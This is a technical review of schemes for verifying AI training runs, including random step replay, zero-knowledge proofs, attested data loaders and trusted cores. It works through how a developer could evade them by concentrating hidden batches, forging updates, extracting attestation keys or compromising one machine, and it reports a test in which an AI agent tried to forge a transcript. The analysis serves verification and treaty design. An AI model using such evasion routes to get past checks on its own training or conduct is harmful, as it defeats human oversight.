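Proving every update of a large model would take thousands of times as much computation as training it. It takes less computation to make the developer commit to a record of every step, then check a few steps at random. The blueprint by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would check the chosen steps with zero-knowledge proofs, so the verifier would never see the model or the data, but nobody has built it yet. *Training Witnesses* presents working software that replays the chosen steps on the developer's own machines. Both designs are good at catching large deviations, but a developer who trains on excluded documents in only a handful of steps will usually go undetected unless the verifier checks a much larger share of the run than either design proposes.

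### Fixing the plan before training

In the blueprint, the developer first publishes a single hash:

h = H(H(specification) ‖ dataset root ‖ root of the initial weights)

The specification is a machine-readable description of one training step. It lists the operations in every layer, the optimiser, the batch size, the random seeds and the order in which the chips add up numbers. The developer keeps it private because it would reveal the model's design, but the hash prevents later changes. The dataset root and the shuffling seed determine which sequences belong in each batch. But the developer picks that seed and could try many before publishing unless the rules also require public randomness.

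The developer next produces a "genesis proof". Once the hash is public, the auditor picks random positions in the dataset. The developer builds a batch from the sequences at those positions and runs one complete training step on it from the committed initial weights. The developer then proves in zero knowledge that each sequence came from the right position and that the step followed the specification. This shows that the developer holds real data behind the commitment and can run the procedure it describes. The proof covers only one step, so the developer could switch to other data right after it.

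### A record of every step

During the run, the chips compute Merkle roots of six lists of intermediate values in each layer, including the layer's input and output. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which has 126 layers, that makes 756 roots per step. The developer publishes them in a chain where each entry includes the one before:

entry_t = H(entry_t−1 ‖ roots for step t ‖ network record for step t ‖ t)

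The developer supplies all the roots and could invent a consistent set for a run that never took place. The network record is meant to prevent this. Large runs spread the work over many machines, which exchange weights and gradients at every step. The auditor attaches a passive device called a tap to the cables between the machines, and the tap hashes the traffic. If training is deterministic, replaying a step produces exactly the same traffic, so the auditor can check the developer's account against this independent record.

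The auditor can also count the exchanges. If the tap recorded 894,018 exchanges and the chain has 894,000 entries, the developer ran 18 undeclared steps. But the tap can't see traffic between chips inside the same machine.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on agreements between rival states, also relies on taps. It proposes making them as simple as possible and impossible to reprogram, which leaves little for hackers to attack. The recorded data stay in the developer's facility, and the verifier receives only signed hashes.

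### Challenging the developer later

Before training, the auditor commits to its own secret random seed. It reveals the seed only after the developer has finished the chain and the auditor has signed the last entry. The seed determines which steps, layers and values the auditor will check, so the developer can't confine its cheating to the parts that won't be checked.

For each chosen step, the developer loads the stored weights, reruns the step on ordinary chips and passes the intermediate values to a zkVM, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. The program in the zkVM checks that the values match the published roots and recomputes only a random sample of them. It reproduces the chips' floating-point rounding exactly, so the check doesn't have to allow for rounding differences, which a forger could exploit.

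Waiting until the end of the run creates a storage problem. Saving a 70-billion-parameter model after each of 894,000 steps would take about 125,000 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest keeping only the last 100 steps and regenerating earlier ones from checkpoints when needed.

Alternatively, the auditor can divide the run into windows and reveal a new seed at the end of each, so that the developer answers the challenges before deleting the data. *SciCheck* uses a similar method, in which the trainer commits to the checkpoints of each pass over the data, keeps the ones drawn for checking and deletes the rest. With windows, the auditor shouldn't announce the total number of checks, because a developer who had seen the last check could cheat freely.

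### Why 4,605 values are enough for one list

A layer's output for 2,048 tokens can contain more than 33 million values, too many to recompute in a proof, so the auditor picks k of them at random to check. If a fraction f of the values is wrong, each pick misses the wrong ones with probability 1 − f, and all k picks miss them with probability (1 − f)^k.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want this probability to be at most 10⁻²⁰ when 1% of the values are wrong:

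0.99^k ≤ 10⁻²⁰

k ≥ ln(10²⁰) / −ln(0.99) = 46.05 / 0.01005 ≈ 4,583

Their figure is 4,605 because they round 0.01005 to 0.01. The length of the list doesn't affect this figure, which is why sampling saves so much work. Directly checking one step of the 405-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens would take about 220 quadrillion constraints, at 110 trillion per token. They estimate that sampling reduces this to 26 trillion.

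The tiny error probability applies only to one list of values in a step the auditor has already chosen to check, not to the chance of choosing the right step. It also depends on the 1% assumption. If the developer falsifies only one value in 10,000, all 4,605 picks miss the false values 63% of the time.

### Claims about what the data contain

The blueprint also lets the developer commit in advance to claims about the run, such as a limit on total computation. A claim can also concern the dataset's content, for example that a public classifier flags less than a stated share of it. The auditor opens random entries, and the proof runs the classifier on them. The auditor applies Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the flagged share of a random sample is likely to be from the true share.

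This works well for large shares but badly for the small ones that matter here. Two copies of the biology papers from *Deep Ignorance*, or 300 million tokens, would fill about 36,600 of the 1.83 billion sequences in the example corpus, a share of 0.002%. To show with 95% confidence that the true share is at most ε above the share in the sample, Hoeffding's inequality requires

ln(20) / (2ε²)

samples. For ε = 0.002%, that is about 3.7 billion samples, twice as many as there are sequences.

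A simpler test needs far fewer sequences. If the classifier flags none of 150,000 random sequences, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would flag less than 0.002% of the corpus. This would be a useful check that the developer hasn't slipped excluded documents back into the corpus before committing to it, provided the classifier recognises them.

### Measurements and estimates

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the blueprint would add about 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model with a budget of $100 million. Only the largest component of this added cost is based on a direct measurement of training.

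| Part of the blueprint | Added cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight chips |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated, assuming a faster hashing program |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Estimated |
| Proofs for challenges | About 0.33% | Estimated |

Making training deterministic slows it more when sequences are longer. The measured overhead was 1.6% at 2,048 tokens and 8.2% at 8,192, the length in the 15-trillion-token example. The measurements don't cover runs that also split individual matrix products across chips. The available deterministic settings lose at least 64% of the bandwidth for the communication this splitting requires, although the effect on the whole run may be much smaller.

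The researchers' estimate for the proof of a full step, about $14,000 or seven hours on 1,024 chips, looks too low because they calculated it for 2,048 tokens. Each value in a weight gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch. A batch in the example run has 16.8 million tokens, so recomputing one gradient value takes 8,192 times as many multiplications. By the researchers' own figures for each operation, this makes the proof of a full step more than 200 times as expensive. The developer could commit separately to the gradient from each group of tokens and let the auditor sample the groups, but the auditor could then miss cheating in a group that wasn't sampled.

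Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues forecast a deployable proof of concept within about three years of June 2026, compared with six to ten years for specialised verification chips. Of the thirteen problems still open, they consider the riskiest to be a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation in the chips' native arithmetic, and say that a fundamental obstacle there would mean redesigning the protocol. Someone also has to work out which bytes on a network cable correspond to which values in the model, and build a tap that can hash at least 400 gigabits per second.

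The base design covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many leading models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. The blueprint has not yet been fully extended to these models, to reinforcement learning or to training across several data centres. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, a funding request for follow-up research, lists experiments and prototypes among the work still to do.

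### Replay instead of proof

*Training Witnesses* avoids most of these difficulties by rerunning the chosen steps instead of proving them. At every step, its software records a hash of the batch, hashes of the optimiser state before and after, and short summaries of the weights before and after, called sketches. A signed chain called the "tape" links these records.

The software then computes a random number from the record to decide whether to replay the step, which had a probability of 1% in the experiments. If it replays the step, it compares the new sketch, the full optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight with the recorded results. Because the random number depends on the record, the developer has to commit to the result of a step before learning whether the software will check it.

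The replay uses an exported copy of the compiled training step, which stops other parts of the developer's code from interfering. The software also measures the size of this copy, because documents could be stored inside it instead of coming from the batches. At 18 bits per token, 300 million tokens take up 675 megabytes before compression, so a limit of a few megabytes should rule this out.

The sketch multiplies each row of a weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with only a few columns. For a row of three weights, take a single column with the entries (1, 2, 2)/3. Changing the row by (3, 0, 0) changes the sketch by 1. Changing it by (2, −1, 0) leaves the sketch the same, because 2·1 − 1·2 = 0. With l columns, any change to a row that leaves the sketch the same must affect at least l + 1 weights. With two or more columns, the sketch therefore detects any change to just one or two weights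 in a row, which a spot check of individual weights would almost never find.

Outsiders can also compute the sketch of a released model and look it up on the tape. Together with a full hash of the checkpoint, this ties the public file to the recorded run.

The proven guarantee is much weaker than the 1% replay rate suggests. A developer who knows the random matrix can look for changes that leave the sketch unchanged. If the smallest sketch has 20 columns, the theorem guarantees only about a one-in-ten-billion chance of catching such a change in a model with 2.02 billion weights.

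The experiments are more reassuring. The researchers tried to change a 100-million-parameter model's output on chosen texts without changing the sketch, but the sketch detected every change they report. Ordinary training on hidden documents isn't designed to evade the sketch, and it also changes the optimiser state. Replaying such a step should therefore expose the hidden training, so 1% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of detecting each false step.

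In a test of a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two H100 chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Much of the extra time comes from copying the optimiser state out of the chips' memory in case the software needs it for a replay. If the overhead stayed the same for a 70-billion-parameter model, a run of 4.4 million chip-hours would need about 830,000 more, but the researchers did not test a model that large.

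### Searching the tape for a text

The tape also lets a verifier check whether a particular passage was in the recorded batches. For every run of L tokens in a batch, the software stores a number as its fingerprint. Suppose L is 3 and each token is a single digit. The text 4, 7, 2, 5 then has the fingerprints 472 and 725. The real system uses a base larger than 10 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime.

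A verifier checking for the passage 7, 2, 5 computes 725 and searches the tape. If the number is missing, no recorded batch contained the passage, because the same tokens always give the same fingerprint. If the number is there, a recorded batch almost certainly contained the passage, though two different passages can have the same remainder. The search can find a passage anywhere in a packed sequence, unless the passage was cut. Like other exact-match searches, it misses reworded passages.

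If the developer releases the model's weights, a verifier can confirm that given texts, such as benchmark questions, are absent from the training record. To confirm what the training data were, the verifier also needs the data and the training procedure. If the developer offers access only through an online service, the verifier can confirm neither the absence of given texts nor the contents of the training data.

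The fingerprints described in *Training Witnesses* also reveal the text. In the small example, subtracting 10 times the first fingerprint from the second gives 725 − 4,720 = −3,995, which equals 5 − 4·1,000, so the first token was 4 and the last was 5. With a large prime, an outsider can try each token in the vocabulary as the first one and see which gives a valid last token. Repeating this along the tape recovers the training data. This does no harm if the developer publishes the data anyway, but a developer with a secret corpus would need a different kind of fingerprint.

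### A signing program on the developer's machine

A program called the attestor signs the tape and decides which steps to replay. It runs on machines that the developer fully controls, so *Training Witnesses* obfuscates it, scrambling the code to make it hard to extract the keys or change the program's behaviour. The researchers assume that the developer can do neither. Their formal proofs rely on a zkVM instead, which they replaced with obfuscation for speed.

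If a developer extracted the keys, it could sign a false tape. It could also work out in advance whether the software would replay a step, and change the record until the software would not replay it. None of the detection probabilities would then hold.

To test the attestor, the researchers asked an AI agent running Kimi K3 to reverse-engineer the software and produce a convincing false transcript. The agent failed after eight hours, though the researchers acknowledge this was not a full security audit. The test is weak evidence that the attestor would withstand a company or government that could spend months on the same task. That risk may be acceptable for the system's first use, a public leaderboard of research models, but not for a treaty. Hardware that isolates the keys from the developer's software would be a stronger basis for trusting the transcripts.

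### How a hidden batch becomes a false update

Suppose a developer wants to train on the 300 million excluded tokens. They fill about 18 of the 894,000 batches. The developer also has to prove membership for every batch and commit to the weights before and after every step. It can try to hide the 18 batches in several ways:

| What the developer records | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| The real batch, with excluded sequences | The membership proof fails |
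| A clean batch and the weights it would really produce | The next step starts from different weights, so the chain breaks |
| Nothing, because the hidden training happens between two steps | The weights change between the steps, so the chain breaks |
| A clean batch and the weights from the hidden batch | Only a check of that step |

To use the last option in the one-weight model, the developer trains on the real batch, which contains the excluded example (2, 5) and moves the weight from 1 to 1.4 at a learning rate of 0.1. The developer instead records a batch of (1, 2) and (1, 3), both from the retained corpus. Their gradients are −1 and −2, so the recorded batch would move the weight to 1.15, but the developer commits to 1.4.

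Both examples pass the membership check, and the next step starts from 1.4, so the chain is unbroken. The only flaw in the record is that this batch doesn't produce this weight. With membership proofs on every batch, training on hidden data therefore leaves a false update in the record. This helps the verifier, because one exact replay can prove that an update is false, but the verifier has to replay that particular step.

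### Finding 18 steps among 894,000

If R of N steps are false and the verifier checks k different steps at random, the chance of finding at least one false step is

1 − C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps from N. With ten steps, two of them false, there are 120 ways to choose three. Of these, 56 miss both false steps, so the chance of detection is 64/120, or about 53%. For the example run, the formula is very close to 1 − (1 − k/N)^18.

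| Steps checked | Share of the run | Chance of finding a false step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.11% | 2% |
| 8,940 | 1% | 17% |
| 34,000 | 3.8% | 50% |
| 137,000 | 15.3% | 95% |
| 202,000 | 22.6% | 99% |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They note that if only one of N steps is false, k checks have about a k/N chance of finding it, and they describe their design as able to detect bulk cheating. In their main example, 1% of the steps are false, and 1,000 checks miss all of them only 0.004% of the time. With 18 false steps, 1,000 checks miss all of them 98% of the time.

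Their formula for undeclared data also shows that smaller additions take more checks to catch. An auditor needs two checks to catch, with 99% confidence, a developer who secretly trains on ten times the declared data, and 49 if the developer adds 10%. Adding 300 million tokens to 15 trillion increases the data by only 0.002%, and catching that takes about 150,000 checks even for 95% confidence. This is slightly more than in the table because the formula allows the auditor to pick the same step twice.

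*Training Witnesses* reports near-certain detection while replaying only 1% of updates, but its experiments spread the hidden text evenly over the run. If the developer puts one excluded sequence in each batch, 300 million tokens affect about 36,600 steps, and 100 random checks have a 98% chance of finding one. Packing the same text into 18 batches reduces the chance to 17%, even with 8,940 checks. The developer therefore does better to concentrate the text if replay must match exactly, but to spread it out if the tolerance is loose, because each step then changes less.

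The paper also argues that, at a 1% check rate, a cheater would need about 100 complete training runs to pass the checks once. This is backwards for small cheats, because a developer with one false step passes 99% of the time on the first attempt, and one with 18 false steps passes 83% of the time.

Eighteen hidden batches might do little harm in models as resistant as those in *Deep Ignorance*, but they would still make the developer's claim false.

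### Single steps or longer stretches

Replaying longer stretches saves storage but makes brief cheating easier to hide. *OVIG* lets the trainer save its state only at the ends of intervals of up to 2,000 steps, which cuts storage by a factor of 1,996. The verifier replays random intervals and checks gradients against a limit calibrated on honest runs.

With intervals of that length, the example run has 447 intervals, and a developer can fit all 18 false steps into one of them. Checking 15% of the intervals finds the false steps only 15% of the time, while checking 15% of individual steps finds at least one 95% of the time. The blueprint and *Training Witnesses* have an advantage because both commit to the weights at every step and can check each step separately.

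Statistical tests cannot replace replay. In *SciCheck*'s experiments, none of the statistical detectors tested could distinguish honest training from invented stretches that copied genuine gradient statistics. Random replays caught the invented stretches about as often as theory predicts, though the models had at most 500,000 parameters.

### What 95% would cost

Replaying 137,000 steps would take about 670,000 chip-hours, or 15% of the computation used to train the 70-billion-parameter model. A government checking compliance with an important treaty might accept that. It would also need either a way to run the replays without exposing the developer's secrets or trustworthy software on the developer's machines.

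Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid that difficulty but are far too expensive for so many checks. At $14,000 each, 137,000 full-step proofs of the 405-billion-parameter model would cost $1.9 billion, 19 times the assumed training budget, even without adjusting for large batches. The blueprint reaches its low estimate because only ten of its 10,610 planned challenges cover a complete step, and most of the others check a single operation.

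A low chance of detection can still deter a developer who would lose a lot if caught. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies a rule from cryptography that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. At a 2% chance, the penalty has to be more than 50 times the gain. At 17%, six times is enough. The threat of losing its licence might deter a company, but a government that expected a decisive military advantage might take the risk.

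### Faults that look like cheating

When many chips run together, some also make errors without any sign of failure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such silent errors in a run of ten million chip-hours. At the same rate, the example run of 4.4 million chip-hours would have about 44 to 440, more than the 18 false steps. If a verifier finds one mismatch, it is therefore more likely to be a silent error than a false step.

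Random checks deter a developer less if it can blame any mismatch on a malfunction. But if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation, false accusations will soon wreck the agreement, according to the draft on verification between rival states. The draft recommends that both sides agree beforehand on a procedure for investigating mismatches in stages.

The blueprint's hashes of intermediate values could help with this by letting a verifier narrow a mismatch down to a single operation whose inputs are correct but whose output is not. A flipped bit should usually make one value in that output wrong, whereas weights from a different batch would make almost all of them wrong.

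## Data loaders attested by hardware: Atlas, AICert and trusted cores

Replaying a sample of steps on the developer's machines requires software that the developer can't alter. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware feature meant to provide this. It isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and signs a statement of which code it ran. A data loader inside a TEE could check every batch against the committed corpus without a zero-knowledge proof. How much outsiders would then learn about the released weights depends on how much of the training also runs inside the TEE.

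### How a machine shows which code it ran

An ordinary digital signature shows only who made a claim. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that developers sign records of their dataset hashes, sampling rules and training code. These signatures would stop a third party from swapping files, but a dishonest developer could sign a false record. With remote attestation, the hardware holds the signing key and signs only what it has itself measured.

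To measure a program, the machine hashes each component before running it and folds the hash into a register:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

A toy version multiplies the old value by 10, adds the component's number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. If the register starts at 0, components 4, 7 and 2 change it to 4, then 47, then 84. If someone replaces the 7 with an 8, the register ends at 94 instead. With a real hash, nobody knows a feasible way to return the register to the expected value.

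The verifier then takes these steps:

1. It sends the machine a random number, so that the machine can't reuse an old statement.
2. The hardware signs the register values and the random number.
3. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates back to the chip maker.
4. It compares the register values with those it computed from the published code.

A machine that trains on GPUs needs two such statements, one from the processor and one from the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the GPU releases its encryption keys only after both pass verification.

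Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is correct. Someone still has to read the code and confirm that it compiles to the measured version.

### A loader that checks every row

For the 15-trillion-token run, the developer would build a loader that contains the corpus root and the rule for choosing batches. At each step, the loader computes the 2,048 positions, reads the sequences and their Merkle paths from ordinary storage, and checks them against the root. If any sequence fails the check, the loader stops. Otherwise it passes the batch to the training step and adds the batch's hash to a running record, which it signs at the end.

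The storage need not be trusted, because altered sequences fail the check. The batches can stay secret, since the loader publishes only the signed result. One processor core can compute the paths' 57 billion hashes in a little over three hours. Hashing the tokens for the whole run takes longer, but less than about ten days on one core.

| What the hardware protects | Is the checked batch tied to the update? |
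|---|---|
| Only the loader | No |
| The loader and all the training, GPUs included | Yes, at every step |
| A core that holds the weights and rechecks ordinary GPUs | Only at the steps it rechecks |

If the hardware protects only the loader, the developer can discard the batch when it arrives and train on something else. The signed record is then about as strong as a batch-membership proof, though producing it takes far less computation.

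The loader would be more useful with a small change: it could withhold the next batch until it receives a commitment to the current weights, then sign the batch and the commitment together. The developer would have to commit to its account of each step before starting the next, and a verifier could later replay a sample of steps.

### AICert: one certificate for code, data and weights

In July 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, and the startup Mithril Security presented AICert, an early attempt to cover the training as well. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe it as a proof of concept for fine-tuning. It relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in most servers that stores measurements and signs them. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* sets out the procedure:

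1. AICert starts a virtual machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the TPM records the system software as it loads.
2. AICert hashes the training settings and data into one register.
3. It packages these inputs and runs Axolotl, an open-source fine-tuning program.
4. It hashes the finished weights into another register.
5. It requests a signed statement of all the registers from the cloud provider.

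According to Mithril Security's instructions, the program has no outside connection during fine-tuning. Otherwise it could download more data after AICert had recorded the inputs.

The certificate covers the code, the data and the weights together, so it ties the dataset to the updates without listing individual batches. This holds only if nobody interferes with the machine while it runs, because a TPM records what the machine loaded but doesn't encrypt memory or isolate the program as a TEE does. The verifier therefore has to trust the cloud provider.

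Aguirre and Millet call the certificates unforgeable but acknowledge that no third party had audited AICert or tested its robustness. They suggest that a verifier could use AICert to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. The certificate alone can't show this because it identifies the data only by a hash, so someone also has to inspect the data. Mithril Security is more careful in its documentation, where it says that AICert proves only where a model came from.

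AICert also accepted only data publicly available online, which rules out a secret corpus. Aguirre and Millet report no training times or model sizes, so there is no measured overhead to compare with that of other systems.

### Atlas: a chain from the filter to the weights

Atlas, built at Intel Labs by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), extends the record to the stages before training. It is unrelated to the search-engine proof system of the same name. Software running beside each stage hashes every input and output file and signs the record with a key from Intel TDX, a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, and a tamper-evident log stores every record.

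A developer with a retained corpus could use three stages:

| Stage | Goes in | Comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Raw documents, filter code | Retained documents |
| Packing | Retained documents, packing code | Packed sequences |
| Training | Packed sequences, initial weights, training code | Final weights |

If the developer adds excluded documents back after filtering, the files that enter the packing stage will not match those that left the filter. The chain can therefore detect this change, which membership proofs and proofs of training both miss. It can also link the released file to the last stage by its hash. Outsiders still need to know that the raw documents and the filter were the right ones.

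Atlas records whole datasets, not batches, so a verifier has to trust that the measured training code uses only the declared dataset. Someone has to check all of that code, which is much longer than a loader.

The prototype works with Kubeflow, a common system for managing machine-learning jobs. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and BGE reranker, a model that sorts search results. They used Intel Xeon processors for BGE reranker. The prototype lengthened training by less than 8%, mainly because it had to write the records. The team calls these tests preliminary and gives no running times, dataset sizes or number of machines.

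Intel TDX protects the processor and its memory, but Atlas did not yet attest GPUs. The signed record can't show that an unprotected GPU computed its gradients from the declared data. Spoczynski and colleagues also left training across several TEEs to future work. Atlas is therefore good evidence that developers can link the stages automatically, but not that they can protect a large training run.

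### How many GPUs fit inside

NVIDIA's H100 has since become the first GPU to offer a TEE on a large scale. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that it left its own memory and the direct links between GPUs unencrypted, so several H100s had to communicate securely through the host computer. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that with TEEs, each training step on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. Sending gradients in larger pieces reduced the GPT-2-XL slowdown to about three times.

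The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the direct links. Asad and Grunseid trained two models on one machine with eight B200 GPUs, switching the protection on and off:

| Model | Time per step, unprotected | Protected | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, dense | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| About 43 billion, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
| 41 billion, dense, 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

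Almost all the added time came from encrypting traffic between the GPUs, while the calculations ran at full speed. An attested environment can therefore already run both a loader and a fairly large model with a modest slowdown, tying each batch to its update.

A frontier run needs many such machines working together, which none of these experiments measured. When the protection is on, a GPU can't send data straight to the network, so the data must go through the CPU over an encrypted path that handled about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU.

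If eight GPUs share a 70-billion-parameter model, each holds 17.5 gigabytes of gradients at 16 bits per weight. A common method of averaging gradients across machines sends about twice that amount, which would take roughly 3.5 seconds. By comparison, 8,192 unprotected chips would finish a whole step of the example run in about 2.2 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. Developers could reduce the traffic by compressing gradients or dividing the model differently, but the 13% from a single machine is not a safe estimate for a cluster.

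Asad and Grunseid expect that a new standard for secure device connections will remove this detour once hardware and drivers support it. Protected groups of GPUs are also getting larger. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, and NVIDIA says it is in full production. A run on 8,192 GPUs would still need 114 of these racks.

### A trusted core that rechecks ordinary GPUs

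Many clusters have older GPUs with no TEE. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) keep the weights in a processor's TEE and send the heavy computation to an ordinary GPU. They aim to certify differentially private training, which limits the effect of any one person's data on a model. The training software clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company may be tempted to leave it out and claim it was added.

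In their design, each step works as follows:

1. A seed from the trusted core determines the batch.
2. The GPU computes the gradients, clips and averages them, and commits to the result.
3. The core rejects the result if it is longer than clipping allows. It then secretly decides, with a probability of 10%, whether to recompute it.
4. The core adds the noise and updates its own copy of the weights.
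5. It sends the GPU the seed for the noise, so that the GPU can make the same update.

The rechecks run in the background, and the core certifies the final model only if all of them pass. To use the design for a retained corpus, the developer would also have the core check each recomputed batch's rows against the corpus root.

Unlike a protected loader, the core makes every update itself and releases the final weights, so the developer can't add an update between two recorded ones or release a different file under the same certificate. This settles two of the three facts about the weights that a membership proof leaves open. The third, whether the GPU used the right batch, remains uncertain for the other 90% of steps.

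If the developer trains on 300 million excluded tokens in 18 steps, a core that rechecks 10% of steps has about an 85% chance (1 − 0.9^18) of catching at least one of those steps. At a recheck rate of 15%, the chance is 95%. A failed check ends the run, but the failure stays on record only if the hardware prevents the developer from restoring an earlier state. Otherwise, the developer could restore that state and retry until the core happened to check other steps.

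### Why a few false steps matter more here

Ge and colleagues deliberately tolerate rare cheating. They tested an attack in which the trainer secretly trains a second model without privacy protection, then forges gradients to move the certified model towards it. Forging 50 steps, which was at most 1% of the run in the language and CIFAR-10 image tests, gained less than one percentage point or score point in all but one task. They conclude that such cheating gains too little to justify the effort.

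That conclusion doesn't carry over to excluded documents. A developer hiding hazardous papers may want one narrow ability, not a better model overall, and Ge and colleagues say their results don't cover every possible goal. In their own CIFAR-10 experiments, 120 forged steps out of 5,000 raised accuracy from 72% to 85% at the weakest privacy setting. The core would almost certainly catch at least one of 120 forgeries at a 10% recheck rate, but a developer might need fewer for a narrow topic.

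The core also has to tolerate small rounding differences between the GPU and the processor, and a cheat could exploit that tolerance at every step. Ge and colleagues therefore have the core keep a running total of the mismatches and stop the run when the total gets too high. Steps with unusually large mismatches get a second, more precise check.

This limits the hidden deviation over the whole run, with a 5% chance of error, to 9.5 times the maximum gradient length for GPT-2 and about 5.5 times for RoBERTa, another language model. The longest honest gradients measured were 65% of the maximum for GPT-2 and 38% for RoBERTa, so in both cases the allowance equals at least 14 ordinary gradients. The biology papers from *Deep Ignorance* would fill only nine batches. The running total improves on a separate tolerance for each step, but it would have to be much stricter to support a claim about a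 few documents.

The measured overhead was low. Ge and colleagues used one RTX PRO 6000 GPU and a protected virtual machine with 64 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. Fine-tuning small adapters on GPT-2 and RoBERTa took 4.4% to 14.9% longer at a 10% recheck rate and 11.7% to 30.2% longer at 15%. Running everything inside the processor's TEE took eight to nine times as long as ordinary GPU training.

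This would be hard to scale up to pretraining. At the same ratio, 10,000 GPUs would need 640,000 processor cores. A 70-billion-parameter model and Adam's two running averages take up 840 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so the trusted core's memory would have to span several machines. A more practical version might use a small group of protected GPUs to recheck the work of many ordinary ones.

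### Trusting the maker and the host

All these arrangements rely on the chipmakers. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that Intel and AMD are responsible for the design, firmware, attestation and encryption keys. A regulator may accept that, but a government checking a rival's compliance may suspect that the chipmaker's government could obtain a signing key. Since a loader needs little computing power, the developer could run the same check on both an Intel and an AMD machine, and a forger would then have to defeat both. Doing this for the whole training run would be far more expensive, and most large runs depend on GPUs from one company.

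Physical access is a more immediate problem. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a current server could extract its attestation keys using equipment costing less than $1,000 (*Attestable Audit*, 2026). A developer with such a key could sign a statement about code that never ran. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Intel and AMD both consider such attacks out of scope. Intel can't repair existing chips with a microcode update, and AMD plans no firmware fix.

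This reflects what the companies designed the products for. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* observes that chip makers gave up resistance to physical attacks to keep TEEs fast, and left cloud operators to guard the machines. That works when a cloud customer wants protection from other customers or intruders, but it works badly when the developer under suspicion owns the building that houses the machines.

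*Attestable Audit* therefore recommends that a neutral third party, such as a cloud provider, host the hardware. *Proof of Cloud* adds a second signed statement showing that the machine belongs to a known provider's data centre. Both measures are sensible for a loader or a trusted core, which a neutral host could run on a few machines. For a full training run, the host would have to supply the whole cluster, but some leading developers own their data centres or belong to companies that sell cloud services. A regulator could instead seal and inspect the machines, but it would then rely on its inspectors as much as on the chips.

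### One bad machine among a thousand

A cluster of 8,192 GPUs with eight per machine has 1,024 machines, and each one has to attest. AICert includes the server's certificate in its measurements, so a user can check that they are connected to the attested machine. Machines in a cluster could identify each other in the same way and exchange gradients only with those that pass attestation. A replacement for a broken machine would have to attest before joining.

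A single forged attestation could defeat this. With 2,048 sequences per batch, each machine handles two. A machine that swapped both for excluded text could feed all 18,300 sequences of the biology papers into the run in about 9,150 steps, or 1% of the total. Every other machine would load the correct data, and the averaged gradients would look normal. Random replays should also cover individual machines' shares of a batch, since replaying one share takes much less computation than replaying the whole step.

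Attestation also can't cover computers outside the system, so a developer could use one to train a starting checkpoint on the excluded papers. The attested program should therefore generate the initial weights from an agreed seed or accept only weights that an earlier attested stage produced.
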